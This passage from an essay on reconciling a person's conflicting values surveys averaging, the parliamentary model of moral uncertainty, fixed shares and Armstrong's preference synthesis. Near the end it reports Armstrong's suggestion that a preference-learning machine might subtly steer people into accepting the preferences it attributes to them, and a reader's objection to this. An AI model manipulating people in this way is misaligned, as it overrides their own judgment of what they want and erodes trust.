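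L. A. Paul raises a different objection, that people can't know the utilities of a self they have yet to become. One could treat this as ordinary uncertainty and assign probabilities to the different values one might have. Paul doubts that a choice made this way would be authentic, because it would rely on evidence about other people instead of the person's own understanding of what matters. But Marian could reasonably consult other parents before having a child, even if their reports couldn't tell her everything.

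Averaging also gives people a reason to become easy to please. Suppose Aneri rates a job as a prison guard at 3 now, but the job would change her so much that she came to rate it at 10. With equal weights, the job averages 6.5 and scores higher than conservation. She could give that future self less weight because she regards the change as corruption, but then she has to distinguish corruption from growth before she can calculate the average.

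The method does better with Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will probably develop cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love it and be equally glad that she had it, so giving any weight to her present preference for a healthy child favors waiting.

### A parliament inside one person

In 2006 Nick Bostrom suggested that someone who is unsure about morality could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability. Newberry and Ord (2021) describe how this might work in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Before each decision, the delegates may trade votes or propose compromises. Each then casts one vote, and a lottery decides the result, so a plan with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The lottery gives smaller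 groups something to bargain with, whereas under majority rule a bloc with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else.

In their main example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She gives 30 per cent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 20 per cent goes to a rule that forbids pork and permits the other two. If she follows the most likely theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. If she also considers how much is at stake under each theory, she probably eats the curry. In a parliament, the delegates for human welfare could give up the pie, since it is only slightly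 tastier, in return for votes on something that matters more to them.

Vote trading could help Marian too. Suppose delegates for music and for family each hold half the seats. On Saturday she can go to a concert, worth 1 for music, or a birthday party, worth 9 for family. In August she can go to a summer school, worth 9 for music, or visit her parents, worth 1 for family. If the delegates vote on each choice separately, each option has an even chance of winning, and the expected total is 5 for each value. If they trade votes, Marian goes to the party and the summer school, and the total is 9 for each value.

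So it matters which decisions the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the same problem for the Nash product. Marian can't list every decision she will face, so she has to group some of them, and different groupings may produce different bargains. She also has to keep the bargain in August, after the party.

A contributor to the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* saw a dilemma in what to tell the delegates. The contributor apparently had in mind a version where the delegates believe in the lottery but the plan with the most votes wins. If they knew the real rule, a bloc with more than half the seats would have no reason to bargain. But if they believe in the lottery, they may vote foolishly. Suppose one plan has 30 per cent of the votes and everyone else thinks it terrible. The others are split evenly among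 seven plans and hardly mind which of the seven wins. They see no point in uniting behind one, so the terrible plan wins. Holding a real lottery would remove the deception, but the terrible plan would then have a 30 per cent chance of winning, and Marian may not want her career to depend on a draw.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 proposed a parliament of extrapolated versions of one person, taken from different starting times and different paths of reflection. Giving every adviser a vote answers Sobel's complaint that there are too many of them, but someone still has to decide which ones get seats. If each of Marian's four reflections on the food bank gets one seat, 10 hours gets three-quarters of the votes and 50 hours gets the rest. If she excludes the evening when she was tired, the two figures get equal shares. Muehlhauser and crazy88 also noticed a worse case, in which most of a person's possible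 lives would drive her insane, so a parliament chosen at random would be mostly insane. To exclude those members, she needs the standard of good reflection that she lacked to begin with.

One of their readers also doubted that the members would serve the original person. They might prolong the debate to prolong their own existence, or each might argue for whatever would make her most like that member. Designers could require the members to represent certain interests, but then deciding what those interests are would be most of the work.

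### Giving each value a fixed share

Marian could set aside a fixed share of her time and money for each value instead of looking for a single verdict. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar policy, in which a donor who is unsure which moral view is right divides her money among the charities that are best according to each view, in proportion to how likely she thinks each view is to be right. They note that some philanthropists already do something like this.

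Fixed shares prevent one extreme value from determining everything a person does. Suppose Marian gives 1 per cent of the weight to the idea that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human. If she adds up scores, the huge number of insects may outweigh everything else she cares about. With fixed shares, the insects get 1 per cent of her money. She also doesn't need to decide how much insects matter compared with music. In the simplest cases, bargaining gives the same result as fixed shares. If each value's score is the number of hours she gives it, and would be 0 without agreement, the weighted Nash product also divides her month into 50, 30 and 20.

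But rigid shares prevent some mutual gains. Suppose Marian has £400 a month to spare, with £200 for her family and £80 for the food bank. A van that costs £250 a month to hire would be worth £200 to her family, for trips, and £100 to the food bank, for deliveries. Neither share is enough to hire it alone, but if £180 came from the family share and £70 from the food bank share, both values would gain. Rigid shares also prevent her from doing more for the food bank in an emergency and making it up to her family later, and she can't divide a career into shares.

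*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version that allows such deals. Imaginary agents, one for each moral theory, receive resources in proportion to their theory's probability and then bargain. Each agent could spend its own share if the talks failed, which also suggests a natural no-agreement point.

The share each value gets still depends on how a person lists her values. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the opposite mix put four-fifths into stocks. Marian would make the same mistake if she counted her daughter, sister and brother as three values and gave each as much as music. One critic objected that a theory should explain why shares should be proportional instead of assuming it. A defender answered that someone who is 80 per cent confident in a theory would naturally give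 it 80 per cent of her resources. Marian has no such probabilities, so she has to decide how much of her life each value deserves, which is most of what she wanted to learn from the rule.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a plan for turning one person's present preferences into a single utility function. As the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains, an AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would have to give it the right assumptions. Armstrong thinks that behaviour alone can never reveal what someone wants, so he starts from the comparisons people make in their heads. The process has four main steps:

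1. The AI collects partial preferences, which are comparisons between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. It uses short hypothetical questions that won't change the person's mind, and records how strongly she feels.
2. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations she hasn't considered.
3. It puts them on a common scale and adds them up, giving stronger preferences more weight.
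4. It uses her meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights, then adds them up again.

Suppose Marian wants to take the orchestra post because she loves music (weight 3) and wishes to impress old classmates (weight 2), but wants to stay because she loves her family (weight 4). The post wins by 5 to 4. But she also wishes she cared less about impressing people, and this meta-preference has a weight of 1.5. It reduces the wish to impress from 2 to 0.5, so she stays by 4 to 3.5. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 0.5, the post would still win, by 4.5 to 4. Weighting meta-preferences in this way avoids the assumption that a desire about a desire always takes priority.

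Armstrong's process corrects factual errors but doesn't seek a reflective equilibrium, so a person who is selfish and content to be so will get a selfish utility function. For preferences about what sort of person to be, he suggests something closer to taking the lowest score than to adding, so that a gain in one respect can't easily make up for a loss in another. For the three career plans, the lowest scores are 2, 5 and 1, which would favour the compromise.

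His worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, concerns a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot dislikes objects moving along the belt but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. To compare them, the process gives both categories the same average value, with the strange result that an egg at the start of the belt counts as better than one on the floor. One of the robot's meta-preferences, that only the bins should matter, then removes the belt from its utility function. That outcome is sensible, but it depends on the robot having a suitable meta-preference, and Marian may not have one for every strange result.

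Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the weighted sum, since people's preferences are rarely completely opposed. An altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games. But the sum produces a compromise only when a middle option satisfies both preferences well enough. For Marian's career plans, an extreme plan had the highest sum at most of the exchange rates.

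One reader doubted that machine learning could extend preferences as the plan requires. Someone may value happy experiences without knowing which physical systems have them, and working that out seems to require philosophy. Armstrong answered that this belongs to the separate problem of connecting a person's concepts to the world. He concedes that there are many ways to carry out the synthesis, and hopes that each would avoid disaster. Avoiding disaster would be enough for a machine that has to act safely, but it would not define precisely what Marian wants.

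Armstrong also foresees that people will reject whatever preferences a machine attributes to them, partly because the machine is telling them what they want. At one point he suggests that the machine might subtly steer them towards accepting the result. A reader replied that people who discovered this would rebel even more. Armstrong's other suggestion, to involve the person in building the function, seems much better. Marian could then see that her wish to impress classmates had almost decided the matter, and say whether she still wanted that wish to count.

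### Acting only where the values agree

Marian could also decline to combine her values and choose one plan over another only when it is better for every value. She then needs no common scale, weights or disagreement point. This doesn't help her choose between plans A, B and C, because whichever of two plans is better for music is worse for family. But if her present job scores 5 for music and 1 for family, plans A and B are each better for both values. She then has good reason to leave, even though she can't say which of the two to choose.

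When her values disagree, she could keep her options open, as Yudkowsky suggests. This makes sense if she expects to learn something or to form a clearer preference, but it is seldom neutral. If the orchestra needs an answer by Friday, waiting means staying at home. If she stops practising while she decides, she may lose the skill that plan A requires. Keeping both lives possible also leaves her less time for each.

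Armstrong's robot shows another kind of caution. It starts to see objects that are neither cubes nor eggs, and it can press a button to stop them coming. If it is scored only on sorting clear examples correctly, it gains nothing by pressing the button, because it can ignore the other objects. But if it might lose points by misjudging a strange object, and it gives possible losses more weight than possible gains, the button is worth pressing. A person who followed this policy would avoid many disasters, but she might also refuse to have a child or take up an unfamiliar art, because she couldn't tell how her present values would apply to her life afterward.

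Acting only when all of a person's values agree is therefore a poor guide to a whole life, but it can help someone who has to act on Marian's behalf. Majority voting, the sum and the Nash product all rank a plan above one that is worse for every value. An adviser who doesn't know which of these rules she would accept can still advise her against staying in her present job while A and B are available. To recommend one of the two, he would have to choose a rule for her or ask her to choose.
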